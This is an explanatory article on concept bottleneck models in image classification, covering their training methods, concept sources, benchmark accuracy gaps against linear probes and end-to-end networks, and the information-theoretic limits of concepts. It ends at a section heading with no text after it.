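# Concept bottleneck models and the accuracy cost of interpretability

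## What a concept bottleneck model is

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, that predicts in two steps. It first scores its input on a list of concepts that people have names for, such as "black wing" or "bone spur", and then predicts a label from those scores alone. A user can therefore see which concepts produced a prediction, and can also correct a wrong score and recompute the label, which is called an intervention. CBMs are often less accurate than end-to-end networks, which are trained from input to label with no concept layer. Much research since 2020 has tried to reduce this loss of accuracy, and some has examined whether the models that reduce it still use their concepts.

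*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the approach its name and its standard example. A radiologist who grades osteoarthritis from a knee x-ray looks for signs such as bone spurs, a narrowed joint space, and hardened bone. The model predicts ten such findings from the x-ray, then computes the severity grade from those predictions alone. Someone who doubts the grade can check whether the model reported a spur. The data cover 36,369 knee observations from 4,172 patients, with findings recorded by radiologists. Even in this simple case, the concepts limited which grades the model could distinguish. Radiologists had recorded most findings only for participants with at least grade 2 in one knee, and the dataset holds zeros for everyone else. The findings therefore could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades.

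The idea predates the name. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues recognised faces, and Lampert and colleagues identified animals, by first predicting human-chosen attributes. End-to-end neural networks soon overtook these models, and according to Koh and colleagues, this led to a general belief that using concepts reduces accuracy. Attribute models remained in use mainly where training examples are scarce, because a class with few or no photographs can still share attributes with better-known classes. Concept layers returned around 2018 inside deep networks built for specific tasks, such as diagnosing retinal disease. The 2020 paper then offered a way to adapt any network by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a loss that trains each neuron to match its concept. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What’s in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than 100 papers on CBMs, including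 two from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

### The concept encoder and the head

Write x for the input, y for the true label and c for the true values of k concepts. The concept encoder g turns x into k predicted scores, ĉ = g(x). The head f turns the scores into a predicted label, so the whole model is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

Task accuracy is how well f(g(x)) predicts y. Concept accuracy is how well g(x) predicts c, averaged over the concepts. The two can differ, and concept accuracy can be misleadingly high when most concepts are absent. In the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues also used, a typical concept is present about one time in ten, so an encoder that always predicted "absent" would be right about 90% of the time. They therefore gave the rarer positive labels more weight in training.

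In practice the concept encoder has a large part and a small part. The large part is the backbone, a pretrained network that turns an image into a vector of numbers called its embedding. The small part turns the embedding into concept scores. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) follows a common recent design: a frozen backbone, a concept layer on top of it, and a linear classifier on top of that. Koh and colleagues instead kept training the backbone on their own x-rays and birds. (Some papers, Knab and colleagues' survey among them, write g for the backbone alone and use another letter for the step from embedding to concepts.)

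### Three ways to train it

Training needs a concept loss L_C, which measures how far a predicted concept is from the true one, and a task loss L_Y, which measures how far the predicted label is from the true label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them. Below, i indexes training examples and j indexes concepts.

**Independent** training fits the two parts separately, and the head learns from the true concepts:

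$$\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}) \qquad \min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$$

**Sequential** training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the head on the scores that g actually produces:

$$\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)$$

**Joint** training fits both parts at once on a weighted sum:

$$\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda \sum_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}) \Big]$$

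An independent head is trained only on correct concepts, but at test time it receives predicted ones, which contain errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) suggests that independent models tend to perform worse because of this mismatch, though Koh and colleagues' independent and sequential bird models performed about equally well. A sequential head can adapt to the encoder's errors. If g predicts bone spurs unreliably, the head can learn to rely on joint-space narrowing instead.

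Joint training also lets the label influence the predicted concepts. Suppose that raising the "bone spur" score on every severely arthritic knee, with or without a spur, improves the predicted grade. This lowers the task loss but raises the concept loss, and the weight λ determines how much the concept loss counts relative to the task loss. As λ approaches zero, the concept loss term vanishes, leaving an ordinary end-to-end network. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

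Koh and colleagues picked the λ with the best task accuracy among models that kept high concept accuracy, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The formula applies λ to each concept, so its effect depends on how many concepts there are. At 0.01, the 112 bird concepts together weigh about as much as the label. On the x-rays, which have only ten concepts, the same value produced scores that matched the true findings less well.

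### A linear head is a table of weights

The head can be any function, and for the x-rays it was a small three-layer network. Far more often it is linear: one weighted sum of the concept scores per class, with the highest sum winning. A linear head is popular because a person can read it. Here is one for three birds and three concepts, with weights invented for the illustration:

| Class | red feathers | black feathers | crest on head |
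|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 |
| Crow | −2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Blue jay | −2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Suppose the concept encoder gives a photograph the scores 0.9 for red feathers, 0.2 for black feathers and 0.7 for a crest. Then:

- Cardinal: 3.0 × 0.9 − 1.0 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 3.55
- Crow: −2.0 × 0.9 + 3.0 × 0.2 − 1.0 × 0.7 = −1.90
- Blue jay: −2.0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 2.0 × 0.7 = −0.30

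The model predicts "cardinal". Raising e to each sum and dividing by the total of the results converts the sums to probabilities, with about 97.5% for the cardinal. The arithmetic explains the prediction, since red feathers contributed 2.7 of the cardinal's 3.55 points. If the red was only an effect of the lighting, a user can set that score to 0. The sums then become 0.85, −0.10 and 1.50, and the prediction changes to "blue jay".

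Nine weights are easy to read, but a head for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, can have millions. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built one on 4,505 concepts in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, which makes about 4.5 million possible weights. They added a penalty on the size of the weights that pushes most of them to exactly zero, and tuned it until each class kept 25 to 35 nonzero weights, which is still a long explanation for one class but short enough for a person to read.

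The scores in the worked example above look like probabilities that a concept is present, which makes real models look better than they are. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, the head received the raw scores from before the conversion to probabilities, which can be any real number. Two photographs that both plainly show a black wing can have different raw scores, and the head can use the difference.

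### Where the concepts come from

Building a concept layer requires deciding which concepts to use and what they mean, which Knab and colleagues call semantics, and how to detect them in an image, which they call grounding. Methods combine different approaches to each, so a phrase like "concepts from a language model" usually describes only one of the two.

In **expert annotation**, people both choose the concepts and label the examples, as the radiologists did. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) attributes the poor scaling of such models to the labour of labelling every concept by hand.

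**Lists written by a language model** replace the expert who chooses the concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They ran each prompt twice, then removed concepts longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, concepts that hardly appeared in the training images, and concepts too close in meaning to a class name. With a similar pipeline on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that filtering removed about a third of the concepts, reducing the average number of distinct concepts per class from 26.42 to 17.49.

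**Similarity to text** replaces the people who label the images. CLIP is a model with two encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To score a photograph on "striped tail", one encodes the photograph, encodes the words, and measures how closely the two vectors align. The result is a similarity with no natural line between "present" and "absent". Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, rescale it by the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the training data:

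$$c = \frac{E_{text}(\text{concepts}) \cdot E_{img}(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

These similarities can serve as the concept scores or as training targets. Oikarinen and colleagues used them as targets. They trained a linear layer on a backbone of their choice to make each neuron's activation track CLIP's score for its concept across the training images, and they dropped any neuron that matched poorly on held-out images.

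CLIP can score any phrase, so the list need not come from a language model either. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) used the same list for several datasets: the 10,000 most frequent one- and two-word phrases from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. The list deliberately includes class names, so "crate" and "candle" are both concepts and ImageNet classes. Oikarinen and colleagues filtered out such overlaps because they would defeat the purpose of an explanation. Turan and colleagues reply that the model never receives the class label, only similarity scores, and must still pick out the useful ones. That is true, but saying that an image shows a crate because it resembles the word "crate" does not explain much.

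**Features that a sparse autoencoder discovers** are detected first and named afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild an embedding from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing. A simple way to name a feature, which Tapli and colleagues describe for an earlier system, is to find the word whose CLIP text vector is closest to it. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) first select the few features a task needs, then give them to an automated agent, which can test a guessed name by generating or editing images to see whether the feature responds to colour or shape. They advise having a person check the names, although their own experiments did not require it. Discovery can turn up patterns that no expert would have listed, but Tapli and colleagues object that concepts drawn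 from visual content miss anything abstract or contextual.

A concept is human-named in the strict sense if a person chose the word and people's judgments about actual images settle when it applies. Only annotated concepts meet this standard, and some of them barely do. Each attribute label in the bird dataset came from a single crowdworker, not a birder, and the workers disagreed about things like whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote per species, so every crow in the training data is labelled as having black wings, even if its wings are out of the picture. A language model's list consists of human words, but no person chose them for the task, and CLIP determines when they apply. People wrote the LAION captions, but the phrases were selected by frequency. An autoencoder's feature has no name until someone or something supplies one, and a person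 who checks that name is judging a detector that already exists. The literature calls all of these models concept bottleneck models, although the degree to which their concepts are human-named varies widely.

### The datasets

Besides the knee x-rays, most of the evidence about accuracy comes from a handful of image datasets:

- **CUB** (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 annotated attributes, of which Koh and colleagues kept the 112 that were common enough.
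- **ImageNet-1k** has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and **ImageNet100** is a subset with 100 of those classes.
- **CIFAR-100** has 60,000 images in 100 classes, each only 32 by 32 pixels.
- **Places365** has more than a million photographs of scenes, such as mountains and living rooms, in 365 categories.
- **CLEVR-Hans** has computer-generated pictures of simple solids in three or seven classes, where the class depends on a combination such as a small cube together with a small metal sphere; in its standard form the training images also contain a misleading shortcut that the test images lack.
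- **COCOLogic** has real photographs whose classes follow compositional rules, so that recognising any single object is not enough.

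## The accuracy gap and the models it is measured against

The accuracy gap is the accuracy of a reference model minus the accuracy of the CBM, in percentage points. Papers use different reference models, and this choice can change the gap by more than any improvement to the CBM.

### Three reference models

Someone deciding whether to use a CBM would naturally compare it with the end-to-end network they would otherwise use. This comparison is the least informative about the bottleneck, because the two models may have different backbones, trained on different data, and only one may have adjusted its backbone to the task.

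A linear probe is a linear classifier trained directly on a frozen backbone's embedding. If the probe uses the same backbone as the concept bottleneck model (CBM), both models start from the same embedding. The gap between them then measures the accuracy the CBM loses between the embedding and the label, including any loss from a penalty that keeps the head's weights sparse.

The third reference model also keeps the concept scores and replaces only the head, for example with a small neural network instead of one weighted sum per class. Any remaining gap comes from the head's simplicity. Koh and colleagues tried this on the knee x-rays, where a linear head and their three-layer head had similar task accuracy.

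Writing A for accuracy, the three comparisons add up:

$$A_{\text{end-to-end}} - A_{\text{CBM}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{end-to-end}} - A_{\text{probe}})}_{\text{backbone and its training}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{strong head}})}_{\text{concept scores}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{strong head}} - A_{\text{CBM}})}_{\text{simple head}}$$

Any of the terms can be negative, and a large negative first term can hide a real loss in the other two. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, a CBM built from GPT-3's descriptions of each class. LaBo reaches 83.97% on ImageNet, 7.84 points above the 76.13% of a standard ResNet-50, an image network from 2015. But LaBo runs on CLIP ViT-L/14, a much larger image encoder, and a linear probe on that encoder scores 83.90%. The backbone therefore accounts for 7.77 of the 7.84 points. A CBM on the same backbone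 could lose five points at its bottleneck and still beat the ResNet-50.

Sparsity complicates the comparison further. Oikarinen and colleagues compared their Label-free CBM with the standard network and also with a version of that network whose last layer is as sparse as the CBM's head. Accuracies are in percent:

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.10 | 76.70 | 48.56 | 76.13 |
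| Standard, sparse last layer | 58.34 | 75.96 | 38.46 | 74.35 |
| Label-free CBM | 65.13 | 74.31 | 43.68 | 71.95 |

On ImageNet, the CBM trails the standard network by 4.18 points and the sparse one by 2.40. On Places365, it trails the standard network by 4.88 points but beats the sparse one by 5.22. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude from the sparse comparison that the CBM does not reduce accuracy. That conclusion is generous. The CBM still trails the sparse network on CUB and ImageNet, and each of its concept scores is a weighted mix of all the backbone's features, so thirty concept scores can carry more information than thirty raw features. The sparse network is a fair reference for someone who has already decided to use a sparse last layer, but it understates the accuracy loss for everyone else.

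### Birds and knees in 2020

Koh and colleagues, who reported the first results, chose their baselines unusually carefully. Their standard model had the same architecture as their CBMs, including a narrow layer with one unit per concept, but was trained on the labels alone. They also trained a version without the narrow layer, and a multitask network that learned to predict the concepts but did not use those predictions to predict the label. Bird results are the share of species misidentified. Knee results are root mean squared errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Lower is better for both.

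| Model | CUB error | Knee x-ray error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.175 | 0.441 |
| Standard, no narrow layer | 0.173 | 0.443 |
| Multitask | 0.162 | 0.425 |
| Joint CBM | 0.199 | 0.418 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.243 | 0.418 |
| Independent CBM | 0.240 | 0.435 |

On the bird dataset, accuracy falls below the standard model's by 2.4 points with joint training, 6.8 with sequential and 6.5 with independent. The drop comes from making the narrow layer match the concepts rather than from its narrowness, since removing that layer from the standard model hardly changed the error. The joint model loses the least accuracy, and it is also the one in which training on the label can change the concept scores.

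The multitask network is the more demanding reference because it was also trained on the concept annotations. The joint bird model is 3.7 points less accurate than it. On the x-rays, the joint and sequential models did slightly better than the standard model, by 0.023, but the multitask network improved on it by 0.016 without a bottleneck. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the radiologists' extra annotations rather than the bottleneck.

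There is still a reason why a bottleneck could help on this task. Radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so little is lost by predicting it from them, and ten numbers are easier to learn from than a whole image. Koh and colleagues worked this out for a simple case in which the concepts are noisy linear functions of d inputs and the label is a noisy linear function of the k concepts. With many training examples, they compared how far an independent bottleneck and a standard regression each remain above the lowest achievable error:

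$$\frac{\text{excess error, bottleneck}}{\text{excess error, standard}} \le 1 - r\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)$$

Here r is the variance of the label noise divided by the sum of the variances of the label noise and the concept noise. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, and label noise with ten times the variance of the concept noise, r is 10/11 and the ratio is at most 1 − (10/11) × 0.99, or 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. The result assumes that the concepts contain all the information the inputs provide about the label, which was nearly true of the knee data and less true of the bird data. It describes an advantage in learning from limited data, and the knee models showed one when a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard model trained on all of it.

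The gap also depends on the test images. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against one type of background, but for the test they shuffled the pairings. The standard model's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint CBM. The joint CBM therefore led by 14.5 points, after trailing by 2.4 on the original images. Species with many different backgrounds share the same wing colour, so a concept detector is less likely to rely on the background. Koh and colleagues do not expect the same advantage from an arbitrary set of concepts.

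### Distillation and stronger backbones

More recent work starts from a frozen backbone and uses the linear probe as its reference. In CBM-Suite, Tapli and colleagues use a small non-linear network as the concept encoder and train it to reproduce a vision-language model's similarity scores, with a linear head on top. They chose a non-linear encoder because linear ones reached nearly the same accuracy with random strings as concepts. On a ResNet-50 backbone, this plain CBM falls well short of the probe:

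| Dataset | Linear probe | Plain CBM | Distilled CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 91.30% | 82.27% | 85.47% |
| Places365 | 47.33% | 33.64% | 35.44% |

The last column comes from knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. The probe acts as the teacher and the CBM's head as the student. For one image, let z be the probe's class scores and s the head's. Dividing both by a number T, called the temperature, and converting them to probabilities gives p for the probe and q for the head. In its standard form (Tapli and colleagues' printed formula leaves out the conversion to probabilities), the loss for an image of class y is

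$$L = \alpha\big[-\log \mathrm{softmax}(s)_y + R(W)\big] + \beta\, T^2 \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The first bracket is the ordinary training loss on the label, plus a penalty R(W) that favours small and sparse weights. The sum is zero when the head reproduces the probe's probabilities exactly and grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. The factor T² keeps this part from shrinking as T rises.

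A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, which gives more weight to the teacher's second- and third-ranked classes. Suppose the probe gives a photograph scores of 4 for husky, 2 for malamute and 0 for sofa. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At T = 2, the value Tapli and colleagues used for ImageNet100 and Places365, they are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Unlike the label, which is only "husky", the softened probabilities also show that the dog looks a good deal like a malamute.

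Distillation closes about a third of the gap on ImageNet100, from 9.03 points to 5.83, and about an eighth on Places365, from 13.69 to 11.89. The concept encoder is fitted beforehand, so distillation changes only the head. At least 3.2 points of the original ImageNet100 gap therefore came from how the head was trained, since a better linear head existed for the same concept scores. Tapli and colleagues caution that researchers still need to check whether distilled heads use label information that the named concepts do not express.

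They also applied distillation to a linear concept encoder, which reached 90.37% accuracy, less than a percentage point below the probe. They advise against this design despite its accuracy.

These figures all use one vision-language model, SAIL, to score the concepts. Tapli and colleagues went on to vary both the scorer and the backbone on ImageNet100:

| Backbone | Linear probe | CBM, SAIL | CBM, CLIP | CBM, SigLIP |
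|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 85.56% | 89.16% | 90.12% |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 89.28% | 92.22% | 91.74% |
| Franca | 94.10% | 88.40% | 93.66% | 93.68% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 93.56% | 95.84% | 96.14% |

The best combination, Perception Encoder with SigLIP, has a gap of only 0.42 points. The scorer mostly matters more than the backbone for the gap, although Tapli and colleagues rightly emphasise that the backbone matters more for accuracy. With the old ResNet-50 backbone, replacing SAIL with SigLIP shrinks the gap from 5.74 points to 1.18. Keeping SAIL and replacing ResNet-50 with Perception Encoder shrinks it only to 3.00.

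A gap in percentage points also shrinks when both models make few errors. With SigLIP, the ResNet-50 probe misclassifies 8.70% of images and the CBM 9.88%, or 14% more errors. With Perception Encoder, the rates are 3.44% and 3.86%, or 12% more errors. The bottleneck therefore increases errors by nearly the same proportion on the stronger backbone as on the weaker one.

### Full ImageNet

Tapli and colleagues compare their result on the full 1,000 classes with two older results, which they copied from the original papers. The last two columns below add the accuracy of a linear classifier on each model's own backbone and the resulting gap.

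| Model | Backbone | CBM | Linear classifier on the same backbone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.97% | 83.90% | −0.07 |
| Label-free CBM | ResNet-50 | 71.95% | 76.13% | 4.18 |
| CBM-Suite | Perception Encoder | 81.56% | not reported | unknown |

The methods can't be ranked by the CBM column, because each row uses a different backbone. CBM-Suite beats Label-free CBM by almost ten points, but the table doesn't show how much of that lead its backbone, Perception Encoder, would have produced without any concepts. CBM-Suite's gap of 0.42 on ImageNet100 can't be used to estimate its gap on the full dataset, which has ten times as many classes to tell apart.

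Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran the older methods on a common backbone, CLIP's ResNet-50, in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*. The probe scored 72.6% on ImageNet, LaBo 72.1% and Label-free CBM 67.5%. LaBo's lead over Label-free CBM fell from 12.0 points to 4.6, so well over half of it had come from the difference in backbones. Other CBMs ranged from 57.0% to 73.1%, and Zhao and colleagues' own reached 74.0%, 1.4 points above the probe. Their method marks a concept as present only if it belongs to the image's true class, so class labels help train the concept layer as well as the head.

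If LaBo's accuracy gap is below zero, it has beaten a linear probe on the whole image embedding because its training found better weights, not because it had extra information about the image. LaBo's concept scores are CLIP similarities, which are linear in the image vector, and its head takes weighted sums of them. Together, these two steps form one linear classifier, so a probe with the right weights could make every prediction that LaBo makes.

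With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.35% across eleven datasets and the probe averaged 51.69%. GPT-3 had already supplied descriptions of every class, and Yang and colleagues initialized the head with extra weight on the concepts written for each one. With all the training data, the probe did better, averaging 87.38% to LaBo's 85.72%. LaBo trailed by 2.64 points on CUB and 4.38 on a dataset of textures, so the zero gap on ImageNet is not typical even of LaBo.

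LaBo also uses a large number of concepts, with 50 per class and about 50,000 for ImageNet. It favours phrases that match few classes and differ from one another. The source of the phrases made almost no difference to accuracy when training data were plentiful. ImageNet accuracy was 84.07% with concepts from Wikipedia and 83.93% with concepts from the dictionary WordNet. Human judges rated GPT-3's concepts as more factual than those from either source, but accuracy did not reflect this.

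### A small gap with about 145 concepts

ANYBOTTLE (October 2026) uses far fewer concepts, 145 on average. Stammer and colleagues report an average accuracy gap of 0.4 points over six image datasets, measured against a two-layer neural network on the same frozen backbone. Such a network can represent more than a linear probe can.

This network is also the teacher that guides the choice of concepts. The candidates are the features of a sparse autoencoder, which Stammer and colleagues can first tune so that the teacher still works on the embeddings it rebuilds. Selection then proceeds in rounds:

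1. A least-squares fit predicts the teacher's outputs from the concepts chosen so far. What it fails to predict is the residual R, with one row per image and one column per class.
2. For the images with the largest residuals, the method compares which patches of the image drive the teacher's output and which drive the current CBM's. Features that are active in patches only the teacher relies on become candidates.
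3. Each candidate j, with activations c_j across the images, receives the score

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^\top R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}$$

A feature scores high if it is active on the images where the CBM still differs from the teacher, and if that difference is in a consistent direction. Each round adds the highest-scoring feature to the set and retrains the head. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which improved chainsaw recognition.

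One of the stopping rules ends the search when the gap to the teacher falls within a set tolerance. A small gap is therefore partly by design, and the number of concepts needed to reach it is more informative. When Stammer and colleagues replaced the scoring with random selection, the gap was 2.1 points with 231 concepts. The scoring clearly helps, but the pool of features must already be very good for random selection to come so close.

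Of the six datasets, the one with the most classes has 102 kinds of flowers. Four are subsets of ImageNet with 10 to 20 classes each, and Stammer and colleagues did not test all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The hardest dataset was a set of skin lesions in seven classes, where the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own final accuracy. Because the features are named after they are selected, the 0.4-point gap measures how well unnamed features replace the embedding, and it would be the same if every name were wrong.

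Text experiments with ANYBOTTLE show that a bottleneck model can beat a weak reference model and still be inaccurate. The task was to sort sentences from medical abstracts by their role, and the reference was ANYBOTTLE's teacher. When the teacher was a language model with no training on the task, ANYBOTTLE beat it by 15.9 points but scored only 43.8%. With a trained teacher, ANYBOTTLE scored 76.0%, 0.02 points below the teacher.

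### Is a trade-off necessary?

These gaps bear on an older dispute. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. The argument is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past arrests. Rudin holds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared. For example, three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences predict arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors.

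Rudin also objects to how people measure the trade-off. Comparisons usually hold the dataset fixed, but in practice an analyst who understands a model can find and fix errors in the data. In a project on electrical failures in New York, algorithms run on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, and the larger improvements came from interpreting results and reprocessing the data. Anyone can also produce an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model until it gets worse.

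Critics sometimes overlook the limits of Rudin's claim. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, and claims only that some forms of it can be built in without losing accuracy. Rudin also accepts that some high-stakes task might need a black box, but had not come across such a task.

The replies mostly narrow the claim instead of rejecting it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, agrees that complex models are not inherently more accurate, but finds a trade-off when the function to be learned is complex and the data are rich enough to fit it. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats interpretability as a constraint on which models a learner may choose, and shows that any relationship between interpretability and accuracy is possible. Such a constraint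 can never improve the best available model, but with limited data it can help a learner find a good one, as in Koh and colleagues' regression. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says the trade-off exists when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one.

Defenders of Rudin's position expect there to be many different, equally good models, which they call the Rashomon effect. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives credit scoring as a case where practitioners found accurate models that were also interpretable.

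Measurements on tabular data show a small cost or none. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, where the best transparent method trailed random forests by less than 5% in accuracy on average, and a policy study that found no direct trade-off. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an interpretable additive model 0.900. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

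Making a model interpretable may also take extra labour, even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) interprets Rudin as replacing the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy with one between interpretability and labour, because an equally accurate interpretable model takes expert work to build. Rudin says much the same, and considers the work worthwhile when the stakes are high. The CBM for knee x-rays needed this kind of work. It matched the standard network only because radiologists had recorded the findings for tens of thousands of knee observations.

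Among the CBM results, the x-ray results are the best evidence for Rudin's claim, since x-rays come closest to data with meaningful features. The gaps on birds and on ImageNet100 with a ResNet-50 are weaker evidence against the claim than they look, because they show only that particular methods lost accuracy. Another interpretable model might have matched the reference, and on ImageNet100 a different concept scorer removed most of the loss. Yang and colleagues take LaBo's results as a sign that accuracy and interpretability are less at odds than people thought. That inference, like any drawn from the near-zero gaps of CBM-Suite and ANYBOTTLE, holds only if the models are interpretable, which a small gap does not show.

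## Whether the named concepts carry enough information

A concept bottleneck can lose accuracy when its concepts do not determine the label. If two bird species match on every listed concept, a head that receives only those concepts cannot tell them apart, however good the backbone is.

### The data processing inequality

In a CBM, the image X determines the embedding Z, the embedding determines the concept scores Ĉ, and the scores determine the prediction. The data processing inequality states that information about the label Y can shrink along such a chain but never grow:

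$$I(Y;\hat{C}) \le I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

The mutual information I is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, usually measured in bits. The scores keep all the image's information about the label exactly when I(Y; X | Ĉ) = 0, meaning that the image adds nothing once the scores are known.

Any rule that turns concept scores into a label can also be applied to images by computing the scores first, so the best rule for images is at least as good as the best rule for scores. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) derives the inequality from this fact alone, without using probabilities or averages. The same reasoning applies to accuracy, so the best possible head cannot be more accurate than the best possible classifier on the embedding.

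The inequality does not imply that a bottleneck must lower accuracy. Concept scores can omit the sky, the branch and the bird's pose, and even some information about the label, without lowering accuracy. Suppose a sharp photograph makes "crow" 90% likely and a blurred one makes it 60% likely, but the concept scores do not record the blur. The best guess is "crow" for both photographs, so accuracy stays the same, but the scores no longer show whether that guess is 90% or 60% likely to be right.

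The inequality also compares the best possible classifiers, and trained ones fall short of them, which is how LaBo could beat a linear probe. It limits the information in the predicted scores by the information in the image, not by the information in the true concepts. Real-valued scores can carry more information about the label than the true concepts do, so I(Y; Ĉ) can be larger than I(Y; C). A limit calculated from true concept values, like the one below, therefore holds only for a head whose inputs contain no information beyond those values.

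### Two classes with the same concepts

Take four equally common classes and three yes-or-no concepts:

| Class | red feathers | black feathers | crest on head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue jay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Crow | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Raven | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Crows and ravens have the same concept vector, so the head gives both the same answer. If it answers "crow", it gets every raven wrong, and its accuracy is at most 75%. More training data or a larger head would not help. In general, the best a head can do is to choose the most common class for each concept vector v:

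$$A_{\max} = \sum_v \max_y P(Y=y,\, C=v)$$

Identifying one of four equally common classes takes 2 bits, and these concepts supply 1.5. The loss in accuracy depends on how common the confused classes are. If crows made up 45% of the photographs and ravens 5%, the same concepts would allow up to 95% accuracy. A fourth concept, "wedge-shaped tail", would separate the two birds and raise that maximum to 100%.

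Koh and colleagues merged two of the knee x-ray grades because of this problem. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as fundamentally limited by the choice of concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept sets usually carry too little information, because labelling many concepts on every image is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which ones a future task will need. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independently trained CBM reached 47.61% accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga also takes the accuracy gaps of models with automatically generated concepts as a sign that their concepts lack information, but a gap can have other causes. On ImageNet100 with a ResNet-50, Tapli and colleagues removed most of the gap by changing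 the model that scored the concepts.

### Missing concepts and mispredicted ones

A CBM can also fail when its concept list is adequate but its encoder gets the concepts wrong. Researchers can separate this problem from missing concepts by giving the head the true concept values. Any error that remains comes from missing concepts or from the head, and the rest came from the encoder's mistakes.

In the bird data, all photographs of a species share one concept vector because of Koh and colleagues' majority vote, and each species has a different vector. The true concepts therefore determine the species, and even a linear head can recover it by counting how many concepts match each species. With these labels, the concepts carry enough information, and the independent model's 24.0% error comes from mispredicting them. But the original annotations record what a crowdworker saw in each photograph,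 and the best classifier that Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained on them for *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reached only 37.5% accuracy.

Small concept errors add up quickly. Koh and colleagues' independent and sequential bird models got each concept wrong 3.4% of the time on average. If errors were independent and equally likely for all 112 concepts, the share of images with every concept right would be

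$$(1 - 0.034)^{112} \approx 0.02$$

Only about 2% of images would have a concept vector with no errors, and the average image would have 3.8 errors. Yet these models identified about 76% of the birds correctly, so the head must often classify a bird correctly even when some of its predicted concepts are wrong.

The head can still identify the right species after a concept error if the species differ in several concepts. If two species differ in only one concept, one mistake is enough to confuse them, which happens 3.4% of the time. If they differ in five and the head goes with the majority, at least three of the five must be wrong. With independent errors, that happens about 0.04% of the time. Concepts that look redundant can therefore be worth keeping.

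Real errors are correlated. A model may misread the wing, back and crown of a bird in shadow all at once. Correlation makes redundancy less useful but leaves more images with no errors. In the extreme case, every concept error of the sequential model would fall on the 24% of birds it misidentifies. Those images would average about 16 wrong concepts each, and the other 76% would have none. The average concept error is the same whether errors are independent or concentrated in this way, so it does not show how often a user will see a fully correct explanation.

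### A score for concept sufficiency

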